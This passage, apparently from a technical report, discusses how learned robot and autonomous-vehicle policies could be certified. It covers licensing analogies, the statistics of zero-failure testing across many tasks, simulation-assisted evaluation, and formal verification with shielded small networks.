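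The scooter example supports Koopman, because a reviewer reading the design could ask what happens at speed, while a tester would find out only by chance. But a reviewer has much less to read when a network's weights determine the behaviour. Basic tests may also catch more than Koopman's example of burst tyres suggests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the latest version of the method, points out that black-box systems can fail in routine driving as well as in rare situations. It also renames the licensing part the "Behavioral Competency Test".

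### What lets a short test suffice for a person?

An examiner can pass a person after a short drive only by taking a good deal for granted:

1. The candidate has ordinary perception and common sense.
2. The candidate is mature enough to cope with situations the test leaves out.
3. The candidate will answer personally for any harm.
4. Different people make different mistakes, so an examiner's error lets through one bad driver.
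5. The person who drives tomorrow is the person who took the test today.

None of these holds without changes for a policy copied across a fleet of robots.

**Perception and common sense.** In the Michigan simulations, Autoware avoided pedestrians at a marked crossing in all 50 cases. When pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 26 of 33 cases, including one that the team considered low-risk. An examiner who saw a human driver yield at the crossing could reasonably expect that driver to yield further down the road. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may be well behind commercial systems, so its failure rate is weak evidence about robotaxis. But the results do show that a system can pass one test item and fail a very similar one.

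In the kitchen, too, someone who can put a knife in a drawer does not need to be tested separately on keeping it out of a toy box, but Alt's tests showed that general-purpose AI models cannot be trusted to avoid such hazards. Sivak and Schoettle's evidence that computers are poor at recognising patterns dates from 2015, and machine vision has improved greatly since. Their reasoning still applies, because an examiner can skip a skill only if every candidate has it.

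Graduated licences assume that drivers mature with practice, so that easy driving prepares them for harder driving. Sivak and Schoettle argue that this does not apply to a self-driving car, which either has the hardware and software for driving at night or does not. Their argument is too strong for learned policies, because developers can retrain them on data from the whole fleet, and practice at one task may help with another. But a policy with fixed weights does not improve during its first thousand hours of work. Koopman accepts that software could reduce drunk and distracted driving, but points out that avoiding foolish mistakes is not the same as showing good judgement.

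A driver who hurts someone may lose their licence or go to prison, which gives them a reason to take care even when no examiner is watching. A policy has no such reason. Responsibility moves to the people and companies around it, and may be hard to assign. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators blamed the company's safety culture, the inattentive safety driver and the pedestrian herself. Clear liability for the manufacturer could partly replace the driver's fear of punishment, and might work better, since a manufacturer can correct every copy of the policy. But it would have to affect design decisions, because it cannot make the policy more careful during operation.

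Human drivers have different weaknesses, while robots running the same policy share theirs. Suppose one in a hundred people who pass a driving test has a dangerous weakness that the test missed. Among 10,000 newly licensed drivers, about 100 will have one. If the same rate applies to policies that pass, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 identical robots has a dangerous weakness and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of dangerous drivers is 100 in both cases, but the worst outcome is far worse for the robots, because they could all fail in the same situation before anyone spots the pattern.

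This is a reason to test a policy for longer. Examining 10,000 people for an hour each takes 10,000 hours, and examiners could spend all of that time on one policy.

A driver's abilities change with age or illness, but usually slowly enough for a check every few years. A manufacturer can replace a whole fleet's policy overnight, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) considers one-time approval a poor fit for software that changes this way. Even an improvement can leave a test result out of date. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after the Michigan team reported it, so the tested version was no longer the current one. Repeating a simulated test after each update is practical, but a regulator would have to require it.

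### Turning a human licence into requirements for software

Regulators could work out what a human licence establishes and look for other ways to establish it, instead of copying the driving test. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. They divide what licensing assesses into four kinds of knowledge and skill, mostly using pilots as examples. The last column of the table adds a counterpart for the kitchen robot.

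| What the licence assesses | Example for a pilot | How to assess it in software | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capability | Fine adjustments during landing | Simulation and tests of component skills | Holding a wet glass |
| Domain knowledge | Interpreting notices about changes to airfields and hazards | Scenarios that require the knowledge, or formal proof | Keeping bleach away from ammonia |
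| Regulatory knowledge | Restrictions in each class of airspace | The same methods as for domain knowledge | Following a ban on carrying hot pans near children |
| Ethical normalisation (knowing which rules matter most) | Letting a failing drone cross a forbidden boundary rather than crash in a populated area | Proof, if the software reasons explicitly about priorities; otherwise scenarios | Dropping a vase to avoid hitting a child |

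The third column omits a written exam because software could memorise every answer and still be unable to apply any of them. People have limited memories, so they have to reason about the subject to answer the questions. Proof is also unlikely to work in the last row for a vision-language-action model, which contains no separate list of priorities to inspect, so scenarios are the remaining option.

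Fisher and colleagues then discuss knowledge, abilities and motives that examiners never check in human pilots. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can tell that an unfamiliar noise is a bad sign, would notice if a wing came off, and does not want to die. No regulation requires any of this, but developers of an autonomous system would have to design for it explicitly. Some checks on people, such as whether the candidate is impulsive or takes criticism badly, become unnecessary for an autonomous system.

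The method works best for tasks that people already need a licence to do, which is where Fisher and colleagues expect autonomous systems to most need certification. Housework requires no licence, so there is no examination to break down, and regulators assume that people already have almost all the abilities the robot would need. Fisher and colleagues also doubt that methods which assume a fixed, finite set of hazards would suit a domestic assistant with care duties.

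### Could a generalist hold a licence for each task?

The comparison has so far counted against learned policies, but it also gives generalists some support. An employer certifying a forklift operator does not have to analyse whether the operator can cook, swim or ride a motorcycle, and having those abilities does not count against the certificate. By the same reasoning, a regulator could license a generalist policy to load dishwashers without finding out whether it can iron shirts.

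Fisher and colleagues point out that an autopilot that operates only at cruising altitude does not need to meet the requirements for landing, even though every human pilot must. Sivak and Schoettle similarly suggest a provisional licence for a car whose manufacturer rules out driving at night and in snow, and a full licence once an improved version passes an unrestricted test. Some US states already tie robotaxi permits to an operational domain.

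The forklift certificate is the best template. On that model, a kitchen robot's licence could specify the robot body, the gripper, the task and the kind of kitchen. A different gripper, a rebuilt kitchen or a near miss would require a new evaluation. New weights would too, although they have no equivalent in the forklift rule.

One difficulty is that task licences for people rely on a lot of competence that nobody tests. OSHA (1998) based the amount of forklift training it required partly on the operator's existing knowledge and skill. A forklift trainer does not have to teach adults to look where they are walking or to avoid handing someone a knife blade first. A robot's licence would have to cover such things for every task, but the manufacturer could assess much of this basic competence once for each robot body and policy version, then add tasks, as pilots add ratings to a basic certificate.

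A more serious worry is that a generalist policy can still use its unlicensed skills on request. If a manager tells a forklift operator to drive a crane, the operator can refuse and has a personal reason to do so. The employer can also lock away the crane's keys. A generalist policy has all its skills in one set of weights, so the employer has no equivalent way to withhold only the unlicensed ones.

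The manufacturer could train the policy to refuse unlicensed tasks. But if the robot relies on that refusal to avoid pouring bleach into ammonia, the refusal is a safety function, and a learned refusal does not come with the evidence engineers normally require for one.

A menu of fixed instructions would be more dependable. When the owner presses a button marked "load dishwasher", ordinary software sends the policy one instruction that examiners have already tested. The owner cannot ask for anything that isn't on the menu, as long as no other channel carries instructions to the policy. An inspector can read and test the menu software in the usual way. However, the owner can no longer give broad instructions such as "clean up".

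Restricting users to a menu of tasks does not restrict what the policy does while carrying them out. While loading the dishwasher, the robot may move a bottle of bleach that is in its way, or empty a glass of unknown liquid into the sink. The test for each task therefore has to include the objects and people the robot is likely to encounter. For the stacking arm there are few of these, because the conveyor brings only cartons and the fence keeps people out. A generalist policy with a fixed instruction could be licensed for that job on much the same terms as a specialist controller. Because almost anything in the house can end up beside the sink, a licence to load the dishwasher would require a far longer test.

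## How much testing would a generalist need?

Elementary statistics gives a rough estimate of how long such a test would need to be. The length depends mostly on how rare a dangerous failure must be and how many separate claims the manufacturer wants to make.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a policy has an unknown probability p of a dangerous failure each time it attempts a task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make so long a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

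(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. For robots, *Physical AI* gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

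Robotics laboratories rarely run more trials than that. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that a team at the Toyota Research Institute settled on 50 real trials per task, policy and condition "by fiat rather than derivation". A policy that succeeds in all 50 could still fail once in 17 attempts.

The 95% means that a policy whose true failure rate is at or above the limit would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below the limit.

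For a robot that works continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than attempts. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ per hour, the chance of running T hours without one is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T of about 3/λ. PL d permits at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so testing against that limit would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and a hundred robots nearly three and a half. No standard sets this test for a learned policy, but it is a fair benchmark if people rely on the policy for their safety as they would otherwise rely on a gate switch.

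*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. Smith (2018) posted a passage from it to a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. The passage uses a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a car meets this target would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

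These figures are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. A policy that fails on average once in 2 million hours is twice as good as the target requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. A policy ten times better than the target has about a 74% chance. After one failure, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned policies in simulation, notes more generally that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as a policy's observed failure rate approaches the limit.

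### One claim for each task

The stacking arm has one task. To support a claim in its safety case that the policy drops a carton dangerously at most once in 10,000 attempts, the integrator would need about 30,000 attempts without a dangerous drop. At ten cartons a minute, that would take 50 hours.

A kitchen robot with 100 tasks needs 100 such claims if each task has to be safe in its own right. It also needs a stricter test for each of them. If every task had a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and all 100 were just over the limit, about five would slip through. To hold the chance of even one wrong claim to 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% equally among the K tasks:

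(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05/K, which gives n ≈ ln(K/0.05)/p.

With p at 1 in 10,000, the numbers are as follows.

| Tasks, each with its own claim (K) | Clean trials per task | Clean trials in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 76,000 | 7.6 million |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 99 million |

When K is 100, the number of tasks multiplies the total number of trials by 100, while dividing the 5% multiplies the trials per task by only about 2.5. At five minutes a trial, 7.6 million trials would occupy 100 robots for almost nine months. A large manufacturer could perhaps afford that, but a university laboratory could not.

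The limit in this example is also lenient. A robot that attempts ten tasks an hour and fails dangerously once in 10,000 attempts has a dangerous failure every thousand hours, a thousand times more often than the PL d limit allows. Showing that a policy meets the PL d limit would take 7.6 billion trials without a dangerous failure. Even a policy ten times safer than the 1-in-10,000 limit would fail dangerously about 76 times in 7.6 million trials, so a realistic test plan has to tolerate some failures and therefore needs even more trials.

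None of this shows that a generalist needs more testing than specialists that do the same work. A hundred specialist controllers with one task each would need the same 7.6 million trials for the same set of claims, because the total depends on the number of claims and not on the number of models. The generalist's disadvantage is that its list of tasks may have no end, and the total can't be calculated without a fixed K.

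### What an average can hide

A manufacturer could avoid most of this testing by claiming only an average failure rate for the robot. About 30,000 trials without a failure, drawn at random from the tasks owners request, would support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, regardless of the number of tasks.

The trouble is what such an average can contain. Suppose 99 tasks each fail dangerously in 0.01% of attempts and the hundredth, putting away knives, fails in 5%. If owners request all the tasks equally often, the average is

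(99 × 0.01% + 5%)/100 ≈ 0.06%.

On average, the robot would comfortably meet a 0.1% limit, but a family that asked it to put the knives away every evening could expect a dangerous failure about every three weeks.

An evaluator who broke the results down by task would probably notice the problem with the knives, which would account for about 15 of the 18 failures in 30,000 trials spread evenly over the tasks. But if only one in 10,000 requests from owners is for that task, a random sample of 30,000 requests would contain about three attempts at it, and there is an 86% chance that all three would succeed. Evaluators therefore need to test rare tasks separately, with a number of trials that doesn't depend on how often people request them.

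Published benchmarks have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for generalist policies, runs each task ten times. Its average over all tasks is fairly precise, but the margin of error on a single task is about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and 19 points when it is near 90%. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 runs per task for conclusions about individual tasks. With 100 runs, the margins are still 10 and 6 points.

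### What do 104 successes in 108 attempts establish?

Bagherieh and colleagues report that AMP1, the agentic policy described earlier, succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts on a real arm, an observed failure rate of 3.7%. The upper limit on the true failure rate is about 8.3%, or one attempt in 12. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of four or fewer failures in 108 attempts.

The trial covered twelve tasks with nine attempts each. AMP1 completed ten of the tasks every time and failed twice each at pouring blue cubes onto a plate and putting a bowl on a plate. For a task with nine successes in nine attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 28%, or 46% if the evaluator makes a claim about all twelve tasks at once. For each of the two tasks with seven successes, it could be as high as 55% even when that task is considered alone.

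The trial was designed to test whether one policy is much more capable than another, and it did that well. It provides little evidence about danger, because the failures it recorded were failures to finish the task. Even if none of the 108 attempts endangered anyone, the upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous failures would be 2.7% per attempt, which is hundreds of times too high for a kitchen with children in it.

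A longer record of the same kind might not fix this. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. It shows that logs recording only that the monitor failed, and not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A robot's log likewise needs to record the type of failure, such as whether the robot dropped a sponge or a knife.

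### Are the trials independent?

All of these limits depend on the trials being independent, and robot trials often are not. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons results may be correlated.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory work, runs long sequences of jobs without resetting the scene, so each job starts from whatever state the previous one left. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* concludes that evaluators should either count whole runs or allow for the dependence. Suppose a robot completes 300 runs of 100 jobs each without a failure. In the worst case, the jobs in a run all succeed or fail together, so the evaluator has 300 independent observations instead of 30,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%.

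Resetting the scene before every job would restore some independence between trials, but it would also remove hazards that arise from sequences of jobs, such as the spray can on a hob the robot has just used. For the kitchen robot, the right unit of testing may be a whole day of housework.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that when a sceptical assessor does not assume that tests are independent, confidence in the system rises with the first clean tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero as clean tests continue. This is presumably because a very long run of clean tests suggests that the tests are near copies of one another. An evaluator therefore needs a reason other than the number of trials to believe that they differ in the ways that matter.

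### Can better test design reduce the number?

Researchers have found several ways to learn more from fewer trials. Most of these methods are designed to measure or compare success rates, and they only partly reduce the number of trials needed to assess rare, dangerous failures.

An evaluator who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as one policy looks better will too often pick the wrong one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method that allows such checks. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false verdict, usually 5%. Software then spreads that risk evenly over the trials and works out whether to stop or continue at every possible running score. Two versions of a towel-folding policy, with success rates of 56% and 92%, needed 19 to 23 trials each for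 a verdict, where a fixed plan had used 50. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to tell apart. One hundred trials per policy were not enough to distinguish success rates of 68% and 76% at placing a carrot on a plate, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that about 500 would be. They also compared two policies on three simulated tasks and required the same policy to do better on all three, allowing each task a 1% chance of error, the same division of error as in the table above. Reaching a decision took 36, 131 and 225 trials, with the most needed for the task where the policies differed by three percentage points.

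STEP relies on independent trials with pass-or-fail outcomes. Its more basic limitation for safety is that if two policies each injure someone once in 10,000 attempts, a few hundred trials will almost always show no injuries for either. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores, which might help. A score for how close the blade came to a hand would provide information even when nobody was hurt, but someone would first have to show that near misses predict injuries.

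**Adding simulation.** Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be wrong in ways that more simulation cannot reveal. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by pairing each real trial with a simulated copy. Their estimate of real performance is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

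The SureSim team tested its method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time and hundreds of extra simulations. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials. For a version of the generalist policy π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. Without the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the saving disappeared.

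The guarantee covers only average performance and requires the real test conditions to be a random sample of the conditions of use. The saving also requires a simulator that predicts individual outcomes. Even when both requirements are met, simulation alone does not reduce the real testing needed for rare dangerous failures. Suppose a million simulated runs and n real trials all finish without a failure. Only the real trials show how often the robot fails where its simulated copy does not, and they put an upper bound of about 3/n on that rate, the same bound they would give without a simulator. To support a lower bound with the same number of trials, the manufacturer needs independent grounds for trusting the simulator for that kind of failure. Such grounds are plausible for a collision but much less so for a child's reaction to a robot.

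*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* varies the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height and the camera viewpoint. A statistical model predicts the policy's score for every combination of these factors, and the evaluator next tests the one expected to improve the model most. In 2,331 real trials over three tasks, this method typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of a budget of 100.

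The model can skip conditions because it assumes that similar conditions are likely to give similar results. That assumption is reasonable for table heights but fails for semantic hazards, such as the glass of bleach that could pass for water. The evaluator also deliberately picks unusual conditions, so the trials are not a random sample of normal use and the 3/n limit does not apply to them directly.

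An evaluator has to know which factors to vary before choosing test conditions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways a task can change into 22 axes, grouped by whether the change affects what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the robot must move. Starting from "put carrot on plate", the evaluator might change the lighting, call the carrot "the orange object" or replace the carrot with a courgette. In more than 1,600 real-world trials on 14 of the axes, open-source vision-language-action models often struggled with changes to the instruction's meaning.

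The taxonomy does not lower the number of trials, but it makes it harder to use them all on one kind of variation. It mostly covers one change at a time, and an evaluator who tests only single changes has to assume that changes that are harmless separately are also harmless together. The robot with the hot soup and the running child is a counterexample. Testing combinations would add many more cases, since 22 axes already make 231 pairs.

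### Does evidence from one task count towards another?

The calculations so far ignore what a policy's tasks have in common. But the policy uses the same weights to grip plates and cups, so its record with 100,000 plates should provide some evidence about how it will handle cups. If competence is shared across tasks, starting each task's count from zero discards good evidence, and 7.6 million is far too high.

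In principle, a safety assessment can combine test results with other evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which concerns events that have not yet happened in the available data, argues that statisticians should put everything they know into the calculation, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes this approach in its reply to the RAND calculation, combining driving records with evidence from design and verification. But it notes that machine learning rules out most established ways of getting that other evidence. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by a co-author of the reply, concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one had beforehand.

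Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence from one setting counts in another. In their example, a car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. The method uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with these statements. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. When added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they raise the assessor's confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further winter driving would add little, because the starting beliefs limit how much winter evidence can count towards summer.

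The exchange rate would differ for a robot, but the argument would need the same premise, that the new task is no more dangerous than the old one. That premise is plausible when the robot moves from handling glasses to handling plastic cups, but false when it moves from cups to knives, even if the grip is similar.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a policy that works with some objects will work with others. Badithela and colleagues trained π0 on seven objects and found that it performed well with many others. Snyder and colleagues had a policy wipe up a spill, and its success rate fell from 80% to 28% when they changed the towel and the mug. That policy was a specialist trained on 150 demonstrations, so a generalist might have done better. Both experiments measured success, but a policy that succeeds at similar rates on two tasks may be more likely to hurt someone in one of them.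 Autoware's perfect record at marked crossings would have been very misleading about how it behaved around pedestrians elsewhere.

To show that safety on tested tasks transfers to untested ones, a manufacturer could list the tasks it means to cover, have an outside evaluator draw some at random, and state each one's maximum rate of dangerous failure before anyone tests it. The zero-failure formula then applies to tasks instead of attempts. If about 60 randomly drawn tasks all meet their limits, the evaluator can be roughly 95% confident that at least 95% of the listed tasks do. At 30,000 trials per task with no dangerous failures, this takes 1.8 million trials, compared with 99 million for separate claims about 1,000 tasks.

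Sampling greatly reduces the amount of testing, but up to 50 of the 1,000 tasks may still be over the limit, and nobody would know which. The evaluator could reduce that risk by testing every task with an obvious potential for serious injury, such as those with knives, hot liquids or cleaning agents, and relying on the random sample for the rest. But some dangerous tasks may not be obvious, which is also a problem for the hazard analysis. If the dangerous failures in the sampled tasks all came from a few causes, such as misjudging the edge of a worktop, the manufacturer could also look for those causes in the remaining tasks.

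### What happens when the tasks or the model change?

An average failure rate applies to a particular mix of tasks. In the knife example, putting away knives made up 1% of requests and the average failure rate was 0.06%. If owners come to trust the robot and that share grows to 10%, the average rises to 0.51%, although neither the robot nor any single task has changed. Separate claims for each task would still hold after the shift, which is the main benefit of the extra testing they require.

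They would not hold under every shift, because the conditions within a task also change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an operational domain by which scenarios can occur and how often each one does. Winter and summer driving take place on the same roads, but with different amounts of rain and darkness. Loading the dishwasher after a children's party is the same task as on a quiet Tuesday, but with more people in the robot's way.

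New weights are a bigger problem because the old trials tested a policy that no longer runs. Without further assumptions, the count of clean trials returns to zero. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 4.5 in AMP1, while keeping the surrounding software, cut its success rate on a simulated benchmark from 82.8% to 35.2%. Updates normally replace an older model with a newer one, and a manufacturer will want to argue that the new version is no worse than the old. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave combined changes of software and surroundings to future work, but the same kind of reasoning could apply. For a generalist, the new version would have to be no worse on every task, not only on average. A hundred specialists have an advantage here because retraining one leaves the evidence for the other 99 intact.

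The pace of updates may matter more than the number of tasks. If a manufacturer replaces the policy every month, it needs about 4,100 robots running nonstop to collect 3 million clean hours before the next version arrives. Only robots already in people's homes are likely to provide that many hours, so families would be living with the policy before anyone had the evidence that it was safe.

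## Can a mathematical proof replace testing?

A proof would avoid that wait because it covers every input in a stated region, including inputs that no trial has reached. Engineers can prove safety properties of small neural networks. They cannot yet do so for a whole vision-language-action model (VLA), but they can sometimes prove that a small layer beneath it keeps the robot within a stated limit.

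### What a solver checks

Let N be a network, X a region of possible inputs and S a set of forbidden outputs. A solver looks for an input x in X whose output N(x) falls in S. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample to study. If it can show that none exists, then

N(x) ∉ S for every x in X,

which is a proof, even though X usually contains infinitely many inputs.

Suppose a small network sets the stacking arm's speed from the carton's weight, the gripper's height and the distance to the pallet. X might contain every combination of a weight up to 20 kilograms, any height and a distance under 10 centimetres. S might contain every speed above 250 millimetres per second. A proof would cover every point in X, whereas a thousand trials would check only a thousand of them.

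*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this question is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, x), so it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Once a solver fixes which of the two each ReLU does, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers handle quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

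Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that a list of three-variable conditions all hold. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test networks that encode 3-SAT. Each input stands for one variable, half of the network computes whether the conditions hold, and the other half rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no known method is fast on all of them.

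Many practical problems are much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tried their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The solver proved that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It also found a counterexample to a different property, which confirmed a fault the team had seen in simulation.

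Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice. The solver's result was correct, but the property did not match what the engineers wanted.

### Why VLAs are out of reach

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about half as many as the backbone of a small VLA. But the properties that solvers check on vision networks are narrow, typically whether small changes to one particular picture could change the label. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses vision transformers, which are closer in design to a VLA, to classify images. Its designers limited the two networks to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because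 transformers are hard to verify.

A safety proof for a kitchen robot would have to cover every image in which a child is within reach of a hot pan. Nobody knows how to specify that set of images as a region X, and a faster solver would not help.

Instructions cause a similar problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so checking them one by one is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible instructions of ten pieces. Limiting the robot to twenty fixed instructions would solve this part of the problem, but not the part caused by camera images.

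For large networks, solvers usually do not compute exact answers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the common compromise, in which the solver calculates an outer bound on everything the network could output. If the bound does not overlap S, the network is safe on X. If it does, the result does not show whether the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds of this kind to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only to attention in its first two layers.

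*CertVLA* (2026) offers a certificate for VLAs, but it covers only physical visual attacks. A policy that resists every such attack can still do something unsafe, such as putting a knife in a toy box.

Solvers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and a new, unfinished tool had 955. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check, which would also help a certifier.

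### Why narrow inputs help

ACAS Xu was a good candidate for proof because its networks have few inputs and its engineers could state the properties in terms of those inputs. A proof about a machine's behaviour over time also needs equations for how the machine moves after each command (its dynamics). Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks' advice, but did not prove that aircraft following it avoid collisions.

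Another benchmark in the competition includes the dynamics of nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. A small network marks some states as safe, and the solver has to show that no marked state breaks a constraint and that the controller always moves the machine from one marked state to another. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, at least according to the equations.

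A specialist controller that stacks cartons using joint positions and a carton's weight could meet all these requirements, but a specialist network that stacks them from camera images could not. The kind of input therefore matters more for proof than the number of tasks. Breadth makes proof harder mainly because a robot with many tasks needs cameras and language to tell them apart.

### Letting a large model feed a small one

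If the inputs are the problem, a designer can still use the large model to understand the scene and use a second network, small enough to verify, to make the final choice of action. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) do this in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* with a design they call FEARL.

The large module, C, condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, z. A mathematical function keeps every number between −1 and 1. The small module, S, has two layers of 32 units. It uses z and readings s, such as laser distances, from dedicated safety sensors to choose the action.

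The engineers then write rules about the sensor readings. For an indoor robot with eleven laser rays, one rule forbids driving forward when the three middle rays all read less than 20 centimetres. In general form, where R is a region of sensor readings,

if s is in R, then S does not choose a forbidden action, for any z between −1 and 1.

The last clause means that the rule holds whatever C sends. Even if C misreads the instruction or mistakes a chair for a doorway, in the verified region S will not drive into the obstacle. The proof also still holds after C is updated, as long as S stays the same, so a manufacturer that replaces its large model every month would not have to redo this part of the evidence.

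S does not obey the rules for every input, so the solver divides S's inputs into a certified region, where it has verified that S obeys the rules, and the rest. While the robot is running, S's actions pass unchanged in the certified region. Outside that region, a shield checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

Corsi and colleagues tested the design in three simulated settings. In the indoor setting, they used two versions of C, one built on SmolVLA, a small VLA. The shield reduced violations to zero in all four cases.

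| Setting | Safety readings | Certified share of inputs | Steps overridden | Violations without shield | Success without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | Position | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom C | 11 laser distances | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 11 laser distances | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
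| Outdoor four-legged robot | Position and heading | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The shield rarely intervened, but it lowered the SmolVLA version's success rate by 12 percentage points. A real indoor robot completed 18 runs with the shield and never collided, while 27.8% of runs without it ended in a collision. On their own, those 18 runs only put an upper limit of about 15% on the collision rate, so any stronger claim has to come from the proof.

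The proof is weaker than the word suggests, because the solver samples points instead of checking every one. It aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is actually unsafe. From this, Corsi and colleagues derive a bound on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × μ.

Here ρ is the 0.5%, μ is the certified share of inputs, and d measures how concentrated the robot's experience is on particular inputs. If the indoor robot met all inputs equally often, d would be 1 and the bound would be 0.005 × 1 × 0.789, or about 0.4% of steps. At four steps a second, that allows 57 violations an hour. Real robots meet some inputs far more often than others, so d is larger, and Corsi and colleagues do not report its value. The true rate may be far below the bound, and a violation does not necessarily injure anyone. Still, the bound is far above the one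 dangerous failure per million hours that PL d permits.

Leaving the shield on all the time would give a stronger safety guarantee, and checking five rules against three possible actions takes almost no computation. Corsi and colleagues argue that checks become slow with many constraints and a continuous range of actions, and that a replacement action may be bad for the task. They also want to know before deployment how much a policy will depend on its shield. These are good reasons to verify S, but they concern speed and performance more than safety.

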